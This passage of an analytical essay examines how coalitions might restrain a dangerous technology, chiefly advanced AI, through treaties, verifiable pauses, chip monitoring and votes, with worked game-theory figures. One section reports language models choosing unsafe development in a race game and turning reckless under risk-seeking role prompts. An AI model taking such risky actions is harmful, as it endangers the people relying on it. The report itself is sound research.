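If only ten large actors can deploy a technology, an authority doesn't need to watch everyone this closely. It would still be a single point of failure. Bostrom warns that if a harmful ideology or special interest captured a world government, the government might never allow the experiments that could show people a better alternative.

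How much risk of tyranny is worth accepting depends partly on how many defectors there would be without the authority. Suppose a lasting tyranny would be half as bad as the catastrophe. Preventing one defector from adding a 9.5% risk of catastrophe over a century would then justify at most a 19% chance of tyranny. If the authority prevented ten defections, which together would add a 63% risk, even certain tyranny would be the lesser evil on this measure. Someone who considered tyranny as bad as the catastrophe would accept at most a 63% chance of tyranny to prevent those ten defections.

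In a reply to Bostrom also titled *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), the economist Robin Hanson objects that people who look for new benefits of stronger governance should look equally hard for new harms. He warns that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules made for extreme and unlikely scenarios may work badly. Other extreme scenarios favour less governance, and the two sets are hard to weigh against each other. Hanson had also seen no data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more damage. That is a stronger objection to policing individuals than to restraining the few states or companies able to deploy a dangerous technology.

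Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes the danger seriously but wants to keep most of the benefits of liberal values and institutions. He contrasts Bostrom's hypothesis with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", in which technologies that make ruin nearly inevitable are extremely unlikely to appear, and sees a range of possibilities in between. Markets supply too little of public goods such as safety, so he suggests making safety more profitable, perhaps by taxing the dangers AI companies create. A government could collect such a tax from companies in its own country, but someone would still have to collect it from other governments.

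The authority might also decide to use the technology itself. Suppose one of the ten actors became powerful enough to stop the other nine but considered only its own losses. It would still gain a net 3.5 units a year by deploying the technology, and nobody could stop it from defecting. Like the monopolist in Fudenberg and Koh's model, it would take a small risk even without competition.

An authority that counted everyone's losses would forbid the technology if it estimated the risk correctly. But suppose it thought each user added 0.01% a year to the risk of catastrophe, when the true figure was 0.1%. It would expect a total loss of 1 unit per user against a gain of 4.5, so it would allow all ten actors to proceed. There would then be about a 60% chance that fifty years would pass without a catastrophe to reveal the mistake.

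Setting up an authority could also provoke the war it was supposed to prevent. If one country seemed likely to become dominant, others would have Fearon's reason to attack it while they still could. This risk would be smaller if the authority grew out of an agreement that gave its members a share of control, but they would first have to agree to give up some of their independence.

### Force agreed in advance

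A treaty could authorise force without creating a government over every area of life. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) proposes an international ban on advancing AI toward superintelligence. Countries would move the expensive chips used to build advanced AI into a limited number of data centres under international supervision. If a country built a forbidden data centre and diplomacy failed to close it, the treaty's members would destroy it with conventional weapons. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues also propose halting dangerous advances while keeping today's safe uses of AI.

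Yudkowsky wants the force to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided", like the force behind tax laws. People know what the law requires and can avoid punishment by obeying it. He opposes violence by individuals because it would turn the public against the cause without stopping other developers.

This approach rules out bluffing and secret attacks. Members must state their threats plainly so that other governments do not misunderstand them. Yudkowsky suggests that Hitler invaded Poland partly because he read Britain's polite warnings as conciliatory. In the comments on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, one reader replied that Hitler relied on a foreign minister who had convinced him that Britain was bluffing. If so, plainer language might not have helped. Another commenter doubted that coercion could control a technology with far more commercial value than nuclear weapons.

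Yudkowsky denies that a ban would require a worldwide tyranny, pointing out that countries slowed the spread of nuclear weapons without one. His proposal is narrower than a world government, but it still relies on the threat of war and applies even to countries that never agreed to it. A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* objected to an earlier version of the proposal on this last point, arguing that attacking a country outside a treaty is not enforcing the treaty. If the great powers could impose the ban on every country outside the treaty, they would together be a central authority for AI.

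Great powers would have more trouble enforcing a treaty on one another than on a small country. In Yudkowsky's example, the United States and China warn North Korea, but neither could safely bomb the other. A treaty backed by force, like a trade club, is therefore likely to work better against small defectors than large ones.

The plan also depends on a very high estimate of the danger. Yudkowsky expects superintelligence to kill everyone if people build it with anything like present methods, and he wants the treaty's members to convince others that they fear it more than they fear using military force. In an earlier statement, quoted in *Eliezer had a response on twitter to the criticism*, he accepted that people could reasonably argue that the treaty did not justify the force it would require. That argument is much stronger if the risk is 0.1% a year. Members could make their threat more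 believable by reserving force for much larger risks, but defectors who took smaller risks would then have no reason to fear an attack.

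## Whether cheating can be caught and answered in time

Some people expect members to police one another, while others think only force will work. They disagree first about timing. Retaliation, exclusion or attack can deter a secret defector only if the others are likely to find out while they can still respond.

The length of that window depends on how fast the technology makes a defector stronger. In the earlier growth example, the defectors' share of the world's wealth would rise only from 5% to about 6% in ten undetected years, and a yearly risk of 0.1% would add up to about 1%. A coalition could catch such defectors late and lose little. It would have to catch them much sooner if the technology could give them a decisive lead within months.

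### A pause that two rivals can check

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries, a leader and a follower, that agree to pause the development of advanced AI. The model is meant as a test for proposals such as Plan A, in which the United States and China would pause from 2035 to 2040. Each country either keeps to the pause or secretly advances, and there are four possible payoffs:

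- C = 2.5 for each country if both pause.
- T = 3.2 for a country that advances while its rival does nothing.
- R = 1.0 for each country if both race.
- S = 0.6 for a country that waits while its rival advances.

In the model behind these numbers, survival is worth 1 to each country and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two split equally unless one races while the other pauses. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one races and 40% if both race. Racing lowers a country's payoff by 0.8, and pausing lowers it by 0.2. So if both pause, each gets 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma.

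Monitoring turns up a secret advance at an average rate of m findings a month. If the response window is w months, the chance of catching a cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). The other country then restarts its own programme, and both get R. Monitoring has to satisfy two limits:

- **Enough to deter.** Cheating doesn't pay if m is at least ξ/w, where ξ = ln[(T − R)/(C − R)] measures the temptation to cheat. Here ξ is about 0.38.
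- **Cheap enough to accept.** Each country pays 27m for monitoring and will not pay more than it gains from cooperating, so m can be at most (C − R)/27, or about 0.056.

The window is 12 months at the start, so deterrence requires about 0.032 findings a month, well within what the countries would pay for. That rate gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, but it is enough to deter cheating because a successful cheat gains just 0.7 over complying, while one that gets caught loses 1.5. A country that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time.

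### Why the agreement runs out

The follower starts six months behind but would need 12 months to catch a paused leader. Most of its progress comes from picking up the leader's methods, and fewer are left to pick up as the gap closes.

During the pause, however, both countries' computing power doubles every six months. A follower that started cheating after one year would catch up in 8.6 months, and one that started after two years would catch up in 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to work faster, which costs more. Once a follower could catch up in less than about 6.9 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than cooperation is worth. That happens at month 18.9, less than a third of the way through a five-year pause.

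| Change to the baseline | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It never begins |

The model's range ends at 31.8 months because it assumes a 36-month pause, and anyone who began cheating later could not catch up before the scheduled restart. Shared safety research makes the pause safer, which raises the payoff from cooperating. An agreement that also stopped computing power from growing would remove the cause of the deadline, because the follower's window would no longer shrink.

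Gan describes the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrative, so the dates are not forecasts. The model also assumes that every finding is true and public, that a country cannot stop cheating once it starts, and that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive no matter when it started. If growing computing power shortened that time too, the agreement could end at month 12.4.

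A more questionable assumption is that a follower gains a decisive advantage by overtaking the paused leader. In the same simulation, a leader that noticed nothing and restarted on schedule would still be first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The agreement needs defending only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

Even when monitoring meets both limits, mutual racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to cheat does better by cheating too. The model shows that a verified pause can hold, but it doesn't show that countries would reach one.

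### The same agreement with a small risk

Gan does not consider risks as small as 0.1%, but the formulas still apply. In the last column of the table, the chance of catastrophe is zero if both countries pause, 0.1% if one advances and 0.2% if both do. The other inputs are unchanged.

| | Gan's baseline | Small risks |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause (C) | 2.5 | 2.80 |
| Successful cheating (T) | 3.2 | 4.20 |
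| Both race (R) | 1.0 | 2.19 |
| Waiting while the rival advances (S) | 0.6 | 0.80 |
| Chance of detection needed to deter | 32% | 70% |
| Response window needed | 6.9 months | 53 months |

The follower's window is only 12 months at the start, so the agreement fails immediately. Monitoring would have to cost less than a quarter as much for the agreement to begin, and about an eighth as much for it to last until month 18.9.

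The main reason is that the countries have less to gain from cooperating. In the baseline, each gains 1.5 over racing, of which 0.9 comes from the lower chance of catastrophe and 0.6 from money it doesn't spend on development. With small risks, the gain from avoiding catastrophe falls from 0.9 to 0.006, so the countries would pay for only 40% as much monitoring. They would also need more of it, because a country that cheats now gains 1.4 if it succeeds and loses only 0.6 if it is caught. Shared safety research cannot help, since the pause is already free of risk.

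Even the remaining gain is doubtful, because a useful technology may pay for its own development. If racing cost no more than pausing, each country would gain only 0.006 from cooperating, and the response window would have to exceed 2,000 years.

The result is less bleak if governments look further ahead. The percentages above cover the whole contest. If each racer added a 0.1% risk of catastrophe each year and governments counted that risk over a century, the total would be about 9.5% with one racer and 18% with two. The window needed would be about 14 months, and the agreement could begin if monitoring cost 15% less.

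Governments might also value survival more than Gan assumes. The baseline sets the value of survival at a quarter of the value of strategic control, although Gan says no evidence guides either number. With the small risks in the table, the agreement could begin at the original monitoring cost if governments valued survival about 90 times as much as control.

Gan's variations show that both low and high risks cause trouble for the agreement. When a race carries a 28% chance of catastrophe and a full 36-month pause is much safer than in the baseline, the agreement barely begins. When a race carries an 80% chance, the leader would at first rather let the follower cheat than start racing, so its threat to respond isn't credible, and the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A very small risk makes the threat credible because restarting the race is hardly dangerous, but it also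 gives the countries little reason to put resources into finding out who has cheated.

### When inspection reveals too much

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider those costs negligible next to the cost of arming or war. They see the main obstacle as the risk that inspectors' findings can also guide an attack, which is the problem that sabotage would worsen.

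An agreement has to require enough openness to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

Coe and Vaynman show that without this conflict, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the suspected side could become transparent enough that cheating would certainly be detected. But they assume that arming only uses up resources, so avoiding it always leaves the rivals with something to share. Giving up a useful technology does so only if the danger to the group outweighs the benefit. This holds among the ten actors in the earlier example, where each defector gains 4.5 units a year and the group loses 10. With only two such actors, the group would lose 2 units, less than the defector's gain, so giving up the technology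 would leave them nothing to share.

Their most striking evidence comes from Iraq, which had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the inspectors wanted access to palaces where he lived. The United States was supporting plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss whether admitting inspectors would endanger the regime. American leaders took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and the United States invaded in 2003.

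Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies and newspapers could count from outside. They could not agree on limits for aircraft or armies, which would have required inspection. Britain resisted inspection partly because it would have revealed how far its military stocks had run down.

During the Cold War, the United States proposed inspecting Soviet missile sites at any time and place, then realised it could not accept such inspections itself. Negotiators later found a way to monitor a missile factory with a sensor that could identify banned missiles without revealing the design of permitted ones.

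Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The settings are important, but three are too few to show how often secrecy, rather than ambition or distrust, prevents a deal. The evidence is strongest for Iraq, where the recordings show what officials feared.

Suppose we add this obstacle to Gan's model by assuming that inspection exposes secrets and so lowers each country's payoff by 0.3 units, a tenth of what it would get from a safe pause before any deductions. The baseline agreement would then last about 12 months instead of 18.9. If the loss from exposure were more than 1.5 units, the countries would refuse the agreement even if monitoring were free. With the small risks, that threshold would be about 0.6 units.

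The conflict between inspection and secrecy depends on what inspectors must look for and what else they would see. Plants that make material for nuclear bombs are few, large and slow, and are often separate from military bases. Turning that material into a weapon takes less space and can happen on many bases, so checking for it exposes more secrets. A large AI data centre is easy to find, but it may hold military plans, trade secrets and the AI models themselves. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this trade-off among the main challenges for AI agreements, along with the difficulty of proving that something isn't happening.

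### What technical checks could find

Some technical checks could, like the missile sensor, show whether a country has complied and reveal little else. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check how countries use large numbers of AI chips. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between them, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and the work of intelligence agencies.

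The methods that rely on people could start soon, though they may fail against a small, loyal group of cheaters. Baker and colleagues expect that countries could get around the hardware methods until engineers make substantial progress, because many of the devices do not exist yet or have not been tested against serious attempts to defeat them.

If all six methods worked independently, each would need only a 6% chance of exposing a secret programme within the response window for their combined chance to reach the 32% that deters cheating in Gan's baseline, or an 18% chance to reach 70%. With only the three methods that rely on people, those figures rise to 12% and 33%. These are minimums, because the methods can fail together. For example, a group loyal enough to lie in interviews probably has few whistleblowers.

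Most of the hardware checks work only on chips that inspectors know about. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compare monitoring known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They conclude that finding hidden chips will become unworkable first, as dangerous projects need fewer chips.

Satellites can usually spot a data centre that draws at least 10 megawatts, enough to run about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre above that size but missed all four smaller ones. A centre with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's or supermarket's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

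If a government hides its chips, even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them might escape notice. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that the 10,000-chip detection limit comes from a single public study, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

The limit also becomes less useful as chips become more efficient. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and chips' performance per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the same computing power would need less than 10 megawatts in about five and a half years. A pause could therefore be enforceable only for a limited time, both because cheats catch up faster and because their data centres become harder to detect.

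Sales records offer another way to search. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million most advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports an estimate by the plan's creators that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. The remaining 1.5% of 20.2 million would be about 300,000 chips. New chips are easier to monitor because only a handful of companies can make them, so if a treaty controlled production, governments would need to search for hidden stocks only at the start.

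A small yearly risk doesn't make any of these methods less effective, but it can persist for generations, and monitoring for that long produces false alarms. Gan assumes there are no false alarms. If each of ten actors had a 2% chance of being falsely accused each year, the chance of at least one false accusation within a decade would be 87%. A coalition that responded to the first alarm by racing would probably not last long. At a yearly risk of 0.1%, it has time to investigate for several months, unless the breach would become decisive sooner.

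### Which agreement gives a defector the smallest lead

An agreement can also be designed so that a country gains little by breaking it first. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) studies a proposed device that would sit beside each AI chip, inside a tamper-resistant case. The device could prove what the chip had done or stop the chip from doing certain things.

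In a verification-based agreement, the devices only supply proof, and countries respond to violations by other means. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips block forbidden computations, and all or most members must approve any change to the rules.

Aarne and Petrie think a verification-based agreement would probably be more stable than the ruleset, unless a breach lasting only hours could be decisive. The ruleset seems safer because no country can suddenly abandon it, but if one country secretly found a way around the rules, its rivals' chips would stay locked while they tried to catch up. Under a verification-based agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they discovered the breach. However, every country would keep a stock of unrestricted chips, so if the agreement collapsed, a very fast and dangerous race could begin.

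In their model, two countries keep to the agreement if

U × (1 − P) × q < 1,

where U is the value of winning a race compared with keeping the present balance of power, P is the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q is the first defector's chance of coming out ahead. With U at 1.5 and P at 10%, the agreement is stable as long as q is below 74%. If P is only 0.1%, the limit is 67%, so a small risk seems to make little difference.

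That is because the model treats losing the race as no better than a catastrophe. At a risk of 0.1%, fear of losing is nearly all that deters defection. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that governments would probably prefer defeat to destruction, which makes defecting more attractive. If losing were worth half as much as the present balance, the limits on a defector's chance of winning would be 61% at a risk of 10% and 50% at 0.1%. An even race gives each side a 50% chance, so at the smaller risk the agreement could tolerate almost no advantage from cheating first. Aarne and Petrie set low-risk cases aside because they doubt that governments would seek an agreement about a danger they considered small.

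### What would settle the question for a given technology

Both sides could learn a good deal from exercises in which one team builds a harmless imitation of the forbidden facility, with a government's help in hiding it, and another team uses the coalition's methods to look for it. If the searchers usually found it within the response window, that would support the view that members can police one another. If they usually failed, a voluntary agreement on that technology would need some other protection. The exercises could also measure how often the searchers accused someone innocent.

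The response window is harder to measure in advance. For AI, one clue is how long it has taken developers to match a rival's results without access to its methods. The coalition would also have to keep checking whether the smallest dangerous facility was shrinking faster than the smallest one it could detect. If so, the agreement would eventually fail, even if it worked well at first.

Mock inspections could test whether it is safe to admit inspectors. After each visit, a separate team would receive everything the inspectors had recorded and try to use it to plan an attack or copy the technology. If the team learned little beyond whether the host had complied, governments would have less reason to refuse real inspections. Their willingness to spend money on monitoring could then show how much they valued the agreement.

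Detecting a breach is of little use if members spend the rest of the window arguing about the evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover what happens after detection, and Gan's baseline assumes that the leader can restart at once. A two-month delay in restarting makes that agreement end eight months sooner. A coalition could rehearse its response as well as its search, and time how long members take to agree that a breach has occurred and to act on it.

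## Whether defectors are greedy, afraid or optimistic

When a coalition catches a defector in time, the best response depends on why the actor defected. Some actors deploy a dangerous technology because they profit from it, some because they expect a rival to deploy it first, and some because they believe it is safe. Sanctions can deter those seeking profit, a credible promise that others will hold back can reassure those who fear a rival, and only better evidence is likely to change the minds of those who believe the technology is safe.

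### Measuring greed and fear

*Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines greed as what a player gains by exploiting a cooperator instead of cooperating in return, and fear as what a player loses by cooperating with a defector instead of defecting too. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (2018) explains that an assurance game contains only fear, while a prisoner's dilemma contains both.

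Each of the ten actors would gain 3.5 units a year by defecting while the others abstain (greed), and would avoid losing 3.5 units a year by defecting if the others defect (fear). Because of greed, a promise that everyone else will abstain is not enough without a penalty for defecting. Once abstaining actors stop trading with defectors, only fear remains, and a believable promise can hold the group together.

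Optimistic actors, unlike greedy or fearful ones, defect because they underestimate the danger. Suppose an actor would gain 0.5 units by deploying the technology. If the true yearly risk is 0.1%, its expected loss is 1 unit, so it has no reason to defect. But if it believes the risk is 0.04%, it expects to lose only 0.4 units and deploys. A penalty would stop this actor too, but so would convincing it of the true risk.

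Reducing the risk of catastrophe can strengthen both greed and fear. In Gan's baseline model of a pause between two countries, greed is worth 0.7 and fear 0.4. With the small risks considered earlier, each is worth about 1.4, so penalties and assurances must both be stronger to prevent defection.

### Whether frightened rivals want to stop

In September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and other industry leaders soon expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* names fear as one obstacle, since each firm may think that if it slows down, a rival will press ahead. But the leaders' statements are weak evidence about their motives, because a greedy firm would also like its rivals to slow down.

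Assurance that others will stop works only on actors that would rather everyone stopped than everyone continued. Two firms might expect their profits to grow 10% a year if both race and 5% if both advance only as fast as safety research. In the model from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, they are better off holding back together only if racing carries a yearly risk equivalent to more than 5%. At 0.1%, both would prefer to race, so they would gain nothing from a promise of mutual restraint, though it might still appeal to governments that care about more than profits.

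Secrecy makes it harder for firms to stop, even when they want to. If a firm can hide its newest systems until release, it can break the agreement and build a larger lead before its rival responds. Opening unreleased systems to inspection would therefore reduce both the reward for cheating and firms' fear that a rival will cheat.

Timing may also matter, since assurances probably help more while the rivals still believe that restraint is possible. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that a race is already under way and that each side expects the other to keep accelerating. Fear of a shared catastrophe then restrains neither side, and the paper predicts that even a smaller disaster that served as a warning would not slow the race. It contrasts this with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which covers the period before a race begins. In that model, restraint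 can be stable if the harm from losing control of the technology would outweigh the benefit of being first.

### An AI race played by people

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) turned a version of Han and colleagues' evolutionary race into a game for human players. They recruited people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each played the role of a company in a race against one other player.

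In every round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from then on each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had gone further won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. A winner who had played unsafely might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds the winner had played unsafely multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

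| Maximum risk | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. They added the 10% group later, and it contained a much larger share of South Africans than the 60% group, which makes the comparison between those two less reliable. They had also expected people's attitudes to risk to matter. Before the race, each player chose one of six gambles, ranging from a sure payment to a large bet, but the choice did not predict how safely they played.

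The researchers found other patterns when exploring the data. The strongest was that players responded to each other, with the odds of an unsafe choice about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just made one. People who began unsafely also tended to make more unsafe choices later, though this link was weaker.

The evidence that falling behind made people reckless is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced their odds of choosing unsafely by about a quarter. That result was barely statistically significant, and only in the analysis that accounted for first-round choices. After a player's own unsafe choice, the estimated effect was the opposite, with players who were ahead taking more risks.

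The experiment also cannot easily separate fear from greed. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60%, two players who are always safe earn 59 units each. If one plays unsafely once, that player wins the whole prize with about a 7% chance of a setback, and can expect about 103 units while the rival gets 8.6. If the rival also plays unsafely once, in a different round, they tie and can each expect about 56. A player therefore gains about 44 units by being the first to play unsafely and about 47 by matching a rival who already has. Copying an opponent's unsafe move could also be retaliation. Pairing some people with a computer they knew would always play safely would help, because fear could not explain their unsafe choices.

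In this experiment, a setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, and even the lowest maximum risk was 10% over the race. The experiment therefore does not test how people respond to a small danger that they share. Lowering its maximum risk to 0.1% would not test that either, because two players who were always unsafe would then earn about 68 units each, more than the 59 they would earn by being safe.

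### The same race played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the same game to seven AI language models. Over the first five rounds, people played unsafely 56% of the time. The models' averages ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Opus 5 at 33%.

The models' strategies were also more extreme and less varied than people's. Some people were almost always safe and others almost always unsafe, with many in between, while each model mostly kept to a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play. People showed all eleven, but 95% of GPT-5-nano's races fell into three mostly safe ones. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%.

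In a separate test, models made unsafe choices 50 to 98 percentage points more often when told they were playing a company executive with a strong appetite for risk than when told they were playing a very cautious one. People's measured attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played. If companies or governments delegated such decisions to AI systems, the choice of model and the wording of its instructions could matter a great deal.

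It is less clear that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in a separate, smaller model, which recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time but worked out how a move changed the state of the race only 22% of the time. The replication also kept the original's private risks of 10%, 60% and 90%, so it provides no more evidence than the original about a small shared risk.

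### When the most optimistic actor decides

Defection doesn't require greed or fear. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a hypothetical case in which twenty countries could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles into the air. All twenty want what is best for the world. Nineteen decide that the plan would do more harm than good, but one disagrees and releases the particles, cooling the whole planet.

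When any member of a group can act alone, whoever has the most favourable estimate of the action's value decides, and that estimate is probably too favourable. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of N actors independently has a probability p of wrongly judging a harmful technology safe, the chance that at least one deploys it is 1 − (1 − p)^N. With 20 actors and a 5% chance of error each, that is about 64%.

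One of their historical examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits "could do little harm", but their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

A defector's fear can also be mistaken. In 1939, the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium might make an enormously powerful bomb possible, and at first he decided to tell nobody. When war broke out, he came to think that Germany was probably working on such a bomb and told colleagues his idea, which set off Britain's bomb project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat, and left the Manhattan Project. Better evidence about Germany might have removed his fear.

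The curse is worst for technologies that are only slightly harmful on balance, because hardly anyone misjudges a terrible one. Suppose each of the ten actors now cares equally about all ten. Each will deploy the technology if it thinks its own gain of 4.5 units is larger than the group's expected loss, so it must estimate the yearly risk at less than 0.045%. If the true risk is 0.1% and about two thirds of estimates fall within a factor of three of it, each actor has about a 23% chance of making that mistake, and the chance that at least one of the ten does is about 93%. If the true risk were 15%, the chance that any of them would make it is practically zero, and only about 6% even if typical errors were as large as a factor of ten.

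### How a group can correct for optimism

Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. The first is for the actors to share their data and reasoning before anyone acts. This addresses disagreement most directly, but some of the information may be too dangerous to share, and well-informed people may still disagree.

Second, each actor can adjust its own estimate. An actor alone in favour of a technology should ask why everyone else who could have deployed it chose not to. Sensible auction bidders reason similarly. They bid less than they think an item is worth because the winner has usually overestimated its value.

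The third remedy is for actors to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a vote or an institution, under the slogan "comply in action, defy in thought". A forum post titled *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* compares voting with acting alone, and points out that the curse applies in full only to actors who naively follow their own impressions. In one of its examples, 15 actors each have a 75% chance of judging correctly whether an action is good or harmful. Both possibilities are equally likely at the start, and the two kinds of mistake are equally bad. Rational actors who cannot communicate should go ahead only about 15% of the time when their own impression is favourable. The table uses the post's formulas.

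| How the 15 actors decide | Chance that someone takes a harmful action | Chance that nobody takes a good one |
|---|---|---|
| Each follows its own impression | 99% | almost nil |
| Each allows for what the others' inaction implies | 43% | 18% |
| They hold a majority vote | 2% | 2% |

Voting does best because it combines everyone's information, but the calculation assumes the actors' errors are independent. If all the actors relied on the same few experts or the same AI model, they could all make the same mistake, and a vote would not correct it.

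A vote will also favour the optimists if only actors able to deploy the technology can take part, because those that gave up the ability as too dangerous will have no say. Bostrom and colleagues also describe a country that wants to vote but intends to go ahead whatever the result. Excluding that country might encourage others to accept the outcome, but it would not stop the country from acting.

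A rule that requires unanimity creates the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic actor decides. Suppose a coalition of twenty can lift its ban on a technology only if every member agrees, and the technology is safe. If each member independently has a 5% chance of wrongly considering it dangerous, there is a 64% chance that at least one will block the change.

### What conformity costs when the majority is wrong

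Bostrom and colleagues admit that following their principle might not have improved history. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret Vietnam War documents, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have disapproved. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* adds the examples of Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. It argues that punishment, loyalty and habit already discourage people from acting alone, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress further.

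These examples are a better argument against conformity in general than against a ban on one dangerous technology. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people may remember lone heroes more readily than lone blunderers. Schindler and Tubman were also opposing people who did not share their idea of the common good, not well-meaning people who had made different estimates. None of these people exposed everyone to a catastrophe that could not be undone.

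Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, suggests how to decide where the principle should apply. Drug researchers can put forward a doubtful molecule because many later tests will catch a harmful one, and markets benefit from entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people reject. The curse is more serious without such safeguards, especially for new technologies, weakly regulated fields and rare but extreme disasters. Data about such disasters are scarce, so people have to rely on theoretical models and reach very different conclusions, which makes the curse worse.

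Even there, a mistaken ban can forfeit large benefits. If the technology in the ten-actor example were harmless, the group would lose 45 units a year if everyone abstained. If it carried the 0.1% risk, the group would lose a net 55 if everyone used it. The two losses are similar in size, but a catastrophe is irreversible, whereas members could lift a ban once they learned that the technology was harmless.

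### Why quiet years settle so little

A technology with a 0.1% yearly risk of catastrophe has about a 95% chance of going fifty years without one, so experience does little to settle a disagreement about whether it is safe.

Pitsuwan (2022), in *Intergenerational Experimentation and Catastrophic Risk*, uses Bayes' rule to show how beliefs should change. If b is the probability someone assigns to the technology being dangerous, and λ is the yearly risk if it is, then after one quiet year b should become

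b(1 − λ) / [b(1 − λ) + 1 − b].

The table applies this rule to an optimist who starts at 10% and a pessimist who starts at 90%. Both observe the same fifty years of use without a catastrophe.

| Yearly risk if the technology is dangerous | Optimist's belief that it is dangerous | Pessimist's belief that it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.6% | 89.5% |
| 1% | 6.3% | 84.5% |
| 15% | 0.003% | 0.3% |

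The two would nearly agree in the end at 15%, but at 0.1% they would remain almost as far apart as when they began, even though both had reasoned correctly from the same evidence.

Experts already disagree widely about the risks of AI. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction from superintelligence are often around 5%, while the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome was 31% in an earlier set of surveys. The figures cover different outcomes, and both are total rather than yearly risks. Roussel and colleagues also caution that such studies are very uncertain.

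In Pitsuwan's model, successive generations decide whether to use a risky technology. Each benefits from its own use but may suffer from a catastrophe that the next generation causes. A generation uses the technology if its belief in the danger is below some threshold, and every period of use without a catastrophe lowers that belief further. Use then continues forever or until a catastrophe reveals the danger. If the belief starts above the threshold, nobody uses the technology, so nobody learns whether the caution was justified. A cautious generation may also hold back because a trial without a catastrophe would encourage its successors to take the same risk.

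Seeing a defector go years without a catastrophe could likewise encourage coalition members to follow it. If the yearly risk is 0.1%, those years should not change members' minds much, but people who mistake a clean record for proof of safety would change their minds far more than Bayes' rule justifies.

Actors cannot safely wait for experience to show whether the technology is dangerous. Someone who starts with a 50% estimate that it is dangerous would need to see one actor use it for about 2,900 years without a catastrophe before lowering that estimate to 5%, or about 18 years if the possible yearly risk were 15%. In either case, a dangerous technology would have about a 95% chance of causing the catastrophe within that time.

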